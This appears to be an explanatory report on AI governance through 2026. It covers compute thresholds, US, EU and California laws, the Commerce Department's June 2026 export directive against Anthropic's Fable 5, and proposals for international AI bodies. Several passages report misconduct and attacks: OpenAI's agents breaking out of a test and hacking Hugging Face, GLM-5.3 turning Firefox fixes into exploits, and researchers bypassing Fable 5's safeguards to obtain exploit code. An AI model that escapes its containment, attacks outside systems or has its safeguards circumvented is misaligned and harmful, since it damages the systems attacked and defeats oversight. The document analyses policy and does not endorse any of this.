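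Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, so attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Each attack would have needed only one click from the victim.

Defenders also use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the article thinks this is overstated because ransomware gangs can change their methods in a week, faster than hospitals can adapt.

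The known harm so far is real but much smaller than the extreme outcomes Seger and colleagues worried about. Nobody can score their claim because it was about what release "may" do. They were right that developers would soon face difficult decisions about whether to release models, and Z.ai's two-week delay is a small example.

### Who restricts open models now

The United States has not done so. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, says Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it so far does not cover open ones.

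China, whose companies make the best open models, has gone further. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of technologies whose export would need permission or be banned, and 23 of the 40 additions concern AI. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an interface to a model that stays in China. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process.

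Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive state data, and from AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. This ban is the strictest part of the controls, but it is narrow. It probably would not cover a commercial model like Kimi, though such a model might still need a licence.

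The list is only a draft, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the list appeared. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days later anyway. If the final list slows such releases, open models could still fade, though because of Chinese secrecy rather than the American secrecy Aschenbrenner had in mind.

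## Training compute as a measure of danger

To examine models before anyone can download them, officials need to know which ones to examine, preferably while companies are still training them. Between 2023 and 2025, lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento all chose the same test, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers whose models exceeded a set number had extra duties.

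A compute threshold depends on a forecast that the models worth watching will be those trained with the most operations. The forecast has no date or probability, but it can still be wrong. A dangerous model may fall below the threshold, or so many harmless ones may exceed it that officials can't examine them all.

### Where lawmakers drew the line

| Law | Line, in operations | What follows for the developer |
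|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Regulators presume "systemic risk", so test the model and reduce its risks |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down |
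| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |

A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days. Few companies had that many chips in 2023, and no known model had reached 10²⁶ when President Biden signed the order. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold and well below the American one.

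*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gave the fullest early defence of these thresholds. More compute usually produces a more capable model, which can do more harm. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and a cloud provider's records can confirm the figure. The figure is hard to fake because 10²⁶ operations require a great many expensive chips, which is also why a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms.

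Heim and Koessler wanted compute to be only a first filter. A model above the threshold would come to officials' attention, and closer study would then determine what precautions it needed. The American order came fairly close to this, since it mostly required companies to report information. The European law imposes heavier duties on companies whose models exceed the threshold, but a company can try to show that its model should be exempt, and the European Commission can apply those duties to a model below it.

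The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

Both sides knew that compute was an imperfect measure, and Heim and Koessler discussed when and how governments should change the threshold. The harder question was whether governments could change it fast enough. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) wrote in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that laws relied on compute mainly because it made possibly dangerous models easy to identify in advance, "albeit imperfectly".

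### How many models are above the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the training compute thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Their median forecast was 165 models above 10²⁵, with a range of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10²⁶, with a range of 45 to 148. They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year.

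The forecast stays open for another two years, and it may be hard to score even then. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025, but it had to estimate the compute for many of them because leading companies rarely publish it. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. He knows the real numbers because he is Anthropic's chief science officer. If outsiders have made the same mistake about other companies, the counts for 10²⁶ are too high.

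Kumar and Manning worried that the growing number of models would strain regulators and burden more developers. Both problems seem manageable, since many of the 165 models would probably be successive versions from the same few companies, and officials could review them together.

Another option is a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, it catches a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But if one company trains a model with 10²⁸ operations, the threshold rises to 10²⁷ and no longer covers models below it, however capable they are.

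### Why capable models fall below it

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose a company trains a model with 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and others later build models that are exactly as good:

| Years later | Operations needed | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
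|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 10²⁵ | No | Level with it |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Training the first model would take 104 days on 100,000 of the chips described above. Three years later, 1,000 chips could train a model equal to it in 48 days.

A government would have to lower its compute threshold by a factor of six every year to keep catching models of this ability. But it would have to raise the threshold to keep the number of covered models small, as Kumar and Manning's figures show, so no single threshold can do both.

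The sixfold rate may be too high for smaller training runs. Davidson (2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*) points out that some new methods help only when the run is large. In his invented example, one method saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the yearly gain in the table were threefold, the equally good model would need 4 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, which is still below the American threshold but above the European one.

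DeepSeek's R1, which trailed OpenAI's o1-preview by about four months, is an early example of a capable model that appears to fall below a regulatory compute threshold. Outside estimates put the training compute of R1's base model at about 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, less than a third of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

A company can also stay below a compute threshold without inventing a new method, by using distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers. Suppose it uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the large model and then 2 × 10²⁵ to train the small one. The small model may be nearly as good, but it falls far below a 10²⁶ threshold if the law counts only its own training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. SB 53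 counts fine-tuning operations, but adding 1% rarely puts a model over a threshold.

Reasoning at the time of use is even harder to capture. Since late 2024, leading models have reasoned at length before answering, so users can get better results by paying for more computing after training. Pistillo and Villalobos treat this as a loophole because counts of training operations exclude that computing.

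A model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Companies then teach it to reason well mainly through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. They were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model in pretraining but scored 137 on the index, against 149 for o3. The comparison between companies is rough, much more so than the one among the Sonnets, because the companies measured pretraining on different data and the index scores come from different test set-ups.

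### What Anthropic disclosed

Kaplan's post of 4 December 2026 contains the strongest evidence against a fixed compute threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of the best models in the world now fall below the American and Californian thresholds, so the forecast behind those thresholds has failed in its simplest form.

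The word "most" allows for exceptions, so the threshold could still be defended. In the forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), participants noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic had not left out the newer stage of training. But one of them, Vladimir Nesov, thought that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10²⁶. If so, the threshold would have worked as a first filter, because it would have caught the models whose hacking ability alarmed governments in 2026.

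Nesov also guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 was below the line, although Anthropic thought it needed special safeguards and released it with protections against biological weapons. If Nesov's guesses are right, the line would have covered the most alarming models but missed this one. The guesses are partly based on what Anthropic charges. Nesov added that methods found in 2026 might cut the compute needed to match Fable 5 from about 3 × 10²⁶ to about 10²⁶, so the line could soon miss models of that class too.

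Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that goes to experiments and answering customers' requests. A company's total compute may therefore predict how fast it can improve its models better than the size of a training run predicts how dangerous the resulting model will be.

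Heim and Koessler's claim was correct when they made it, and their advice to use compute only as a first filter has held up better than the fixed thresholds. Hooker was right that the link between compute and risk would change quickly. Hooker also claimed that the thresholds would fail to reduce risk. That claim cannot be scored, partly because President Trump revoked the US executive order in January 2025, before anyone could see what difference it made.

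### What lawmakers have added

California's legislators tried to deal with the problem early. A draft of SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. SB 53, which passed a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, only has officials recommend changes to the legislature. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53, preferred compute to other measures of a model's cost, but advised combining it with other kinds of evidence and allowing for its replacement.

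SB 53 adds a revenue test that puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Revenue is easier to check than compute and does not shrink when algorithms improve, but the test misses a small company with a dangerous model. The legislature acknowledged this gap in a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), which says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need another law.

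SB 53's revenue test doesn't fully make up for the limits of its compute threshold, because some duties apply only to "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must report serious incidents involving one. A rich company that gets excellent results from a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has neither duty for that model.

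SB 53's best-known gap came from its reporting threshold, not its compute threshold. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, the state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. That threshold is based on harm, such as deaths or injuries, so a lower compute threshold would not have made the incident reportable. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

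New York and Illinois have copied much of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out such laws, still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make. The recommendations announced in November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training through to release, and let officials order a shutdown in an emergency. If the legislature adopts them, developers that stay below 10²⁶ operations would also have some duties.

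AI companies have proposed other measures. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it avoids the problem in the worked example. But it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which might make models less safe. METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, but that its models' capabilities had not improved correspondingly faster. Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model with measures of whether it can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI.

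On 7 December 2026 the California senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would require large developers to publish monthly figures, open to independent checks, on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and serving customers. It would also cap the compute they use to build more capable systems. Unlike the earlier laws, which used compute as a sign of how dangerous a model would be, the bill therefore uses it to measure how fast a company is moving.

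Better algorithms would erode this cap as well. If a company gets six times as much from each operation after a year, an unchanged cap slows it far less than legislators intended. Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses the bill in *RTFB*, notes that it lets officials move the limits over time. The bill therefore depends on the state being able to measure efficiency inside companies and act on the result within months.

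## Laws, agencies and enforcement

For its proposed cap on compute to work, California would need to pass the rule, staff a body that understands the subject, gain access to the models, and enforce the rule against a company that resists. Governments tend to acquire these abilities one at a time. Most of the claims from 2022 to 2024 were about passing rules or enforcing them.

Altman suggested licences to the Senate in May 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues discussed them that summer. In October, British officials wrote that regulation would lag behind the technology and that governments would lack full insight into what private firms were doing. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung had argued that parts of the EU's planned AI law would spread abroad through the "Brussels effect", in which companies that must meet European rules may find it cheaper to sell one compliant product everywhere, and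 other governments may copy the law. The adopted AI Act set dates for each part to take effect, which implied a prediction of when Europe would be ready.

| Claim | Ability | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023: the government should consider licensing the strongest models | Passing a rule | Advice, so no grade |
| State of AI Report, 2022: a politician will back regulating AI labs like biosafety labs | Passing a rule | Right direction, wrong date |
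| British officials, 2023: regulation will lag behind the technology | Passing a rule | Held |
| British officials, 2023: governments will lack full insight into firms | Access | Held, but an easy call |
| AI Act, 2024: most high-risk duties apply from August 2026 | Enforcing | Failed |
| AI Act, 2024: officials can enforce the rules on general-purpose models from August 2026 | Enforcing | Held |
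| State of AI Report, 2024: the EU will soften the Act's early implementation | Enforcing | Right direction, wrong date |
| Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022: firms will follow parts of the EU's rules worldwide | Enforcing | Cannot be scored |

### Licences for the strongest models

A forecast that Congress would take Altman's advice by the end of 2026 would have been wrong. The safer forecast in May 2023 was that nothing would change, and it has been correct for three and a half years.

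The 2022 State of AI Report forecast that within a year an elected politician in Britain, the United States or the EU would back regulating AI labs like biosafety labs, which must use stricter containment for more dangerous germs. The 2023 edition marked this as a miss because no politician had backed that approach, although calls for regulation had grown.

American politicians later proposed giving the government power to block dangerous AI models. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have created an AI Safety Review Office to evaluate models for national security risks and ban the deployment of risky ones, but the bill lapsed (AGORA, 2024). In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models,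 and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman described, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if that happened in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028, more than five years after Altman testified.

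Hashim notes that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration had adopted something like licensing without a statute, after promising the opposite.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI needed no vote in Congress, so it was quick to issue and easy to undo. It gave federal agencies tasks with deadlines, and on its first anniversary the White House said they had finished more than 100 on time, including the NTIA report on open-weight models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it (CGTN, 2026).

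Few people in 2023 recorded how long they expected Biden's executive order on AI to last. From July 2024, when the Republican platform promised to repeal it, its chance of surviving was roughly the Democrats' chance of winning the election. Any company or official who planned around its reporting duties beyond January 2025 was in effect assuming a Democratic win.

Trump's hands-off policy lasted about as long as the order it replaced. By May 2026, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models because models such as Anthropic's Mythos could find security flaws quickly, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, according to the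 law firm Pillsbury.

### Europe's calendar

The EU took more than three years to agree on the AI Act, and repealing it would take another vote of governments and Parliament, but its deadlines proved easier to move. Among the uses it allows, the Act sets the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software used in hiring or education. Most of these requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

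The EU delayed these duties through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Garrigues, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other European laws already regulate, a delay of a year. The duties still do not apply, so the EU did not keep to its original timetable for the part of the Act that most companies had worried about.

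The EU kept to other dates in the AI Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the rules that the European Commission and national authorities could enforce from that day. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and AI-made images, audio and video must carry labels. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and those with the most advanced models must also reduce risks such as hacking and loss of human control. Enforcement of the outright bans began too. The EU added to the bans while it was postponing other duties. Since 2 December 2026 they have also covered AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

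Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission's AI Office will use its powers, because fines usually follow long investigations.

The State of AI Report predicted in 2024 that early implementation would be softer than expected after lawmakers worried that they had overreached. A year later it scored the prediction as partly correct, because the Commission was phasing in duties and relying first on a voluntary code. The 2026 delay fits the forecast much better, though it came after the prediction's deadline. Politicians defended the delay as simplification and as protection for European competitiveness.

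Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the softening is mostly cosmetic. Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment fixed neither problem while Brussels "bought (itself) more time". If Raposo is right, the same argument will return in 2027, and forecasters would have no reason to treat the new dates as firmer than the old ones.

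The delay also makes the Brussels effect hard to grade. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies were most likely to follow European rules worldwide for high-risk systems sold by large American firms, and the rules for those systems do not apply yet. More than 180 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI content, but signing shows only that they intend to comply in Europe. The evidence that other governments are copying the EU is weak so far. The American states that regulate frontier models chose narrower laws than the EU's, and the federal government opposes the EU's whole approach.

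### State laws and the attempt to override them

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the kind of law that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is close to the British judgement of 2023, and it implies that if rules are bound to lag, legislators should write ones that go out of date slowly.

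Disclosure laws depend on enforcement, and the early signs are mixed. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California found that its law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order to fight state AI laws with lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money, and the Justice Department later joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. However, only Congress or the courts can override a state law, so the order cannot do so by itself.

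In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft in Congress that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, but it included a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By December, none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would override stronger state laws, which Hashim calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. None of the three has passed, so in the United States only states have frontier AI laws in force.

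### The institutes

Governments did better at hiring than at passing laws. When the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute started work in June 2023, the science department had one AI researcher, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Within a year the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested a frontier model before its release. In its tests of public models in spring 2024, even basic tricks got past the safeguards. Britain had passed no AI law, so the institute depended on companies to give it access voluntarily.

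The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its work to serious risks with security implications, leaving out questions such as bias and free speech. That June, the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into a testing body called CAISI, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Both bodies continued after a change of government, but President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

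CAISI, the American body, has had a less secure position than the British one. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that CAISI announced new agreements to test models and then, according to a person familiar with the matter, had to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its June order. The finished order gave CAISI no role and directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities.

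The British judgement that governments would lack full insight into firms was correct, though the word "full" made it almost impossible to get wrong. It was least accurate about finished models. By 2026 AISI was running some of the strongest ones with their safeguards switched off, which few people in 2023 would have expected of any government. Officials know much less about what companies do before a model is finished. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that public estimates of its training compute were too high, which suggests how far off officials relying on them could have been.

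### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. That Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

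Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours and kept its other models available. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict the most advanced models. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the order that made vetting voluntary.

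The letter cited national security but did not explain the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern, which became public over the following days, was that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

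The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises the government's case as put by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a grave weakness in Anthropic's model, that officials had asked the company to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. By his account, the government used export controls reluctantly and as a last resort.

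Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known. Before launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The company also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant, so a rule that any narrow bypass justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this order met none of those standards.

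Later tests supported Anthropic on the technical point, though Anthropic ran them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that all eight models tested could write the same demonstration code. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American export order could have switched off.

### Whether export law covers a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods and technology with both military and civilian uses. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

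The "deemed export" rule also let the order apply to people inside the United States. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. So if using Fable 5 counts as receiving its technology, a French engineer in San Francisco needs a licence, just as a user in Paris does.

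Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two problems with it. Commerce cited a regulation about military intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals and did not identify the military intelligence use. It also cited a power to place temporary controls on emerging technology, which fits better but does not settle whether access is an export.

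The second problem is harder for the government. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but never see the model's weights or code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that a rival could use the answers to copy the model by distillation. But giving someone a finished program is not a deemed export under the rules, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

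Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the legal basis at least plausible. He argued that some answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyber attacks. That would justify blocking those answers, and might justify a total ban if the filters did not work. The published letter did not rely on this theory, since it named the two models and not any particular outputs. Rozenshtein also noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

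A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a model over the internet is not an export and that the models and their answers are information the government cannot restrict in this way. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### How access returned

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that safeguards were now good enough to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, could use the model again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department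 lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the proposed scale, severity depends on how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it.

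If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on that scale's first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. The government has not published its own scale, so outsiders cannot tell what score would lead it to send another letter.

### Capacity or improvisation

The directive shows a very strong ability to enforce. A single letter took a commercial product away from users worldwide in an evening, which no European regulator has done to a frontier model. The other three abilities were much weaker. No public rule specified what Anthropic had done wrong, and the most recent presidential order had ruled out mandatory permission. The government had skilled testers, but CAISI, which is part of the department that sent the letter, had no role in the new system. By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers later judged both the old and new safeguards to be extremely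 strong. Officials had access to the model before release, but the evidence that led them to act came from Amazon.

The order was also poorly suited to its purpose. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that users sign up with an email address, can hide their location with common software, and could have passed Fable's answers to anyone abroad. A ban by nationality therefore made sense only as an indirect way to shut the model down. The ban also cut off foreign allies who had been using the models to defend their networks.

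Supporters of the government can reasonably say that speed matters more than orderly process when a model may help attackers. If officials thought the bypass was dangerous and the company would not withdraw the model, waiting for Congress would not have solved the problem. The controls lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic came out of them with a stricter filter and firmer promises of early access. This is a fair defence of acting, but it doesn't explain why officials gave the company no detailed reasons or why other models with the same capabilities stayed on sale.

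Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the restrictions. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order. But officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI released the model to a short list on the day Lutnick relaxed the order on Mythos 5, and said such reviews were not sustainable. OpenAI's treatment makes a grudge a less likely explanation for the restrictions as a whole, though only Anthropic was under a legal order.

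What the government did in June 2026 is better described as improvisation, but it has since become an established practice. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The government is therefore acquiring staff and access after using its enforcement power, and Congress may write the rule last.

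### Did anyone expect export law?

Altman and Anderljung et al. both pictured a regulator setting standards that developers would meet before release. Aschenbrenner's forecast that national security would draw the US government into AI was closer to the situation in 2026, although he expected the government to help build the technology. None of them appears to have predicted that officials would stop a finished product by treating its users' questions as exports.

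The tool was already visible in October 2022, when the same bureau used the same kind of licence to control chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with its AI diffusion rule, which would have put the weights of some closed models on the control list. Even that rule concerned obtaining a copy of a model, not chatting with it. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, saying it would have stifled American innovation. When the department wanted to control a model a year later, it no longer had the rule best suited to doing so.

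The House's remote access bill of January 2026 came closest to a forecast. Its supporters saw that remote use would matter but assumed that Commerce needed a new law before it could act. A lawyer who studied the bill that spring might well have concluded that an order like the one of 12 June was unlikely.

The order also produced a version of the Brussels effect, though the rule came from Washington. Siegmann and Anderljung's mechanism works when a company cannot cheaply separate the customers a rule covers from the rest. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so Americans also lost access to the model under a rule about foreigners. Europe's rules for high-risk systems may yet spread in the same way, but only if companies find it as hard to separate European customers from others.

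## International agreements and export controls

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two models with one letter, but it has no such power over a company in Beijing. A government that worries about models built abroad can try to agree rules with the countries that build them, or it can try to deny those countries the chips they need. People made forecasts about both between 2022 and 2024. Nobody can grade the forecasts about agreements without first deciding how strong an agreement has to be. These are six forms, from weakest to strongest:

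| Form | What a state takes on | Nearest example by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | Nothing beyond its words | Bletchley, Paris, New Delhi |
| Shared science | Lending experts to a joint assessment | International AI Safety Report, UN scientific panel |
| Voluntary pledge | A promise about conduct, with no penalty | Seoul commitments, which companies made |
| Incident channel | Having someone to answer when the other side calls | US and China, agreed in September 2026 |
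| Binding treaty | Legal duties | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
| Inspection | Letting outsiders check | None between rivals |

The boldest proposals of 2023 were for inspection. Most of what governments have delivered since is in the first two rows.

### The call for an inspectorate

In May 2023, six days after Sam Altman testified to the Senate, he and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, so the world was "likely to eventually need something like an IAEA". The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They proposed that any AI project above a set level of capability or computing power answer to an international authority that could inspect systems,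 require audits and restrict releases.

The claim cannot be scored, because it says only "eventually" and describes what the world would need rather than what would happen. If read as a forecast that such an agency would exist by 2026, it was wrong. The founders also suggested that companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries would then make them law. Events have roughly followed that order, with the company pledges in Seoul in 2024 and then the European and Californian laws, but the last step, an international body, has not been taken.

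Two months later Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, considered four bodies that might be useful. The eleven researchers, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, took a model for each from an existing organisation:

- A commission to establish what experts agree on, like the UN's climate panel.
- An organisation to set safety standards and perhaps check compliance, like the bodies that oversee aviation and nuclear energy.
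- A partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI, like the vaccine alliance Gavi.
- A joint safety research project, like the physics laboratory CERN.

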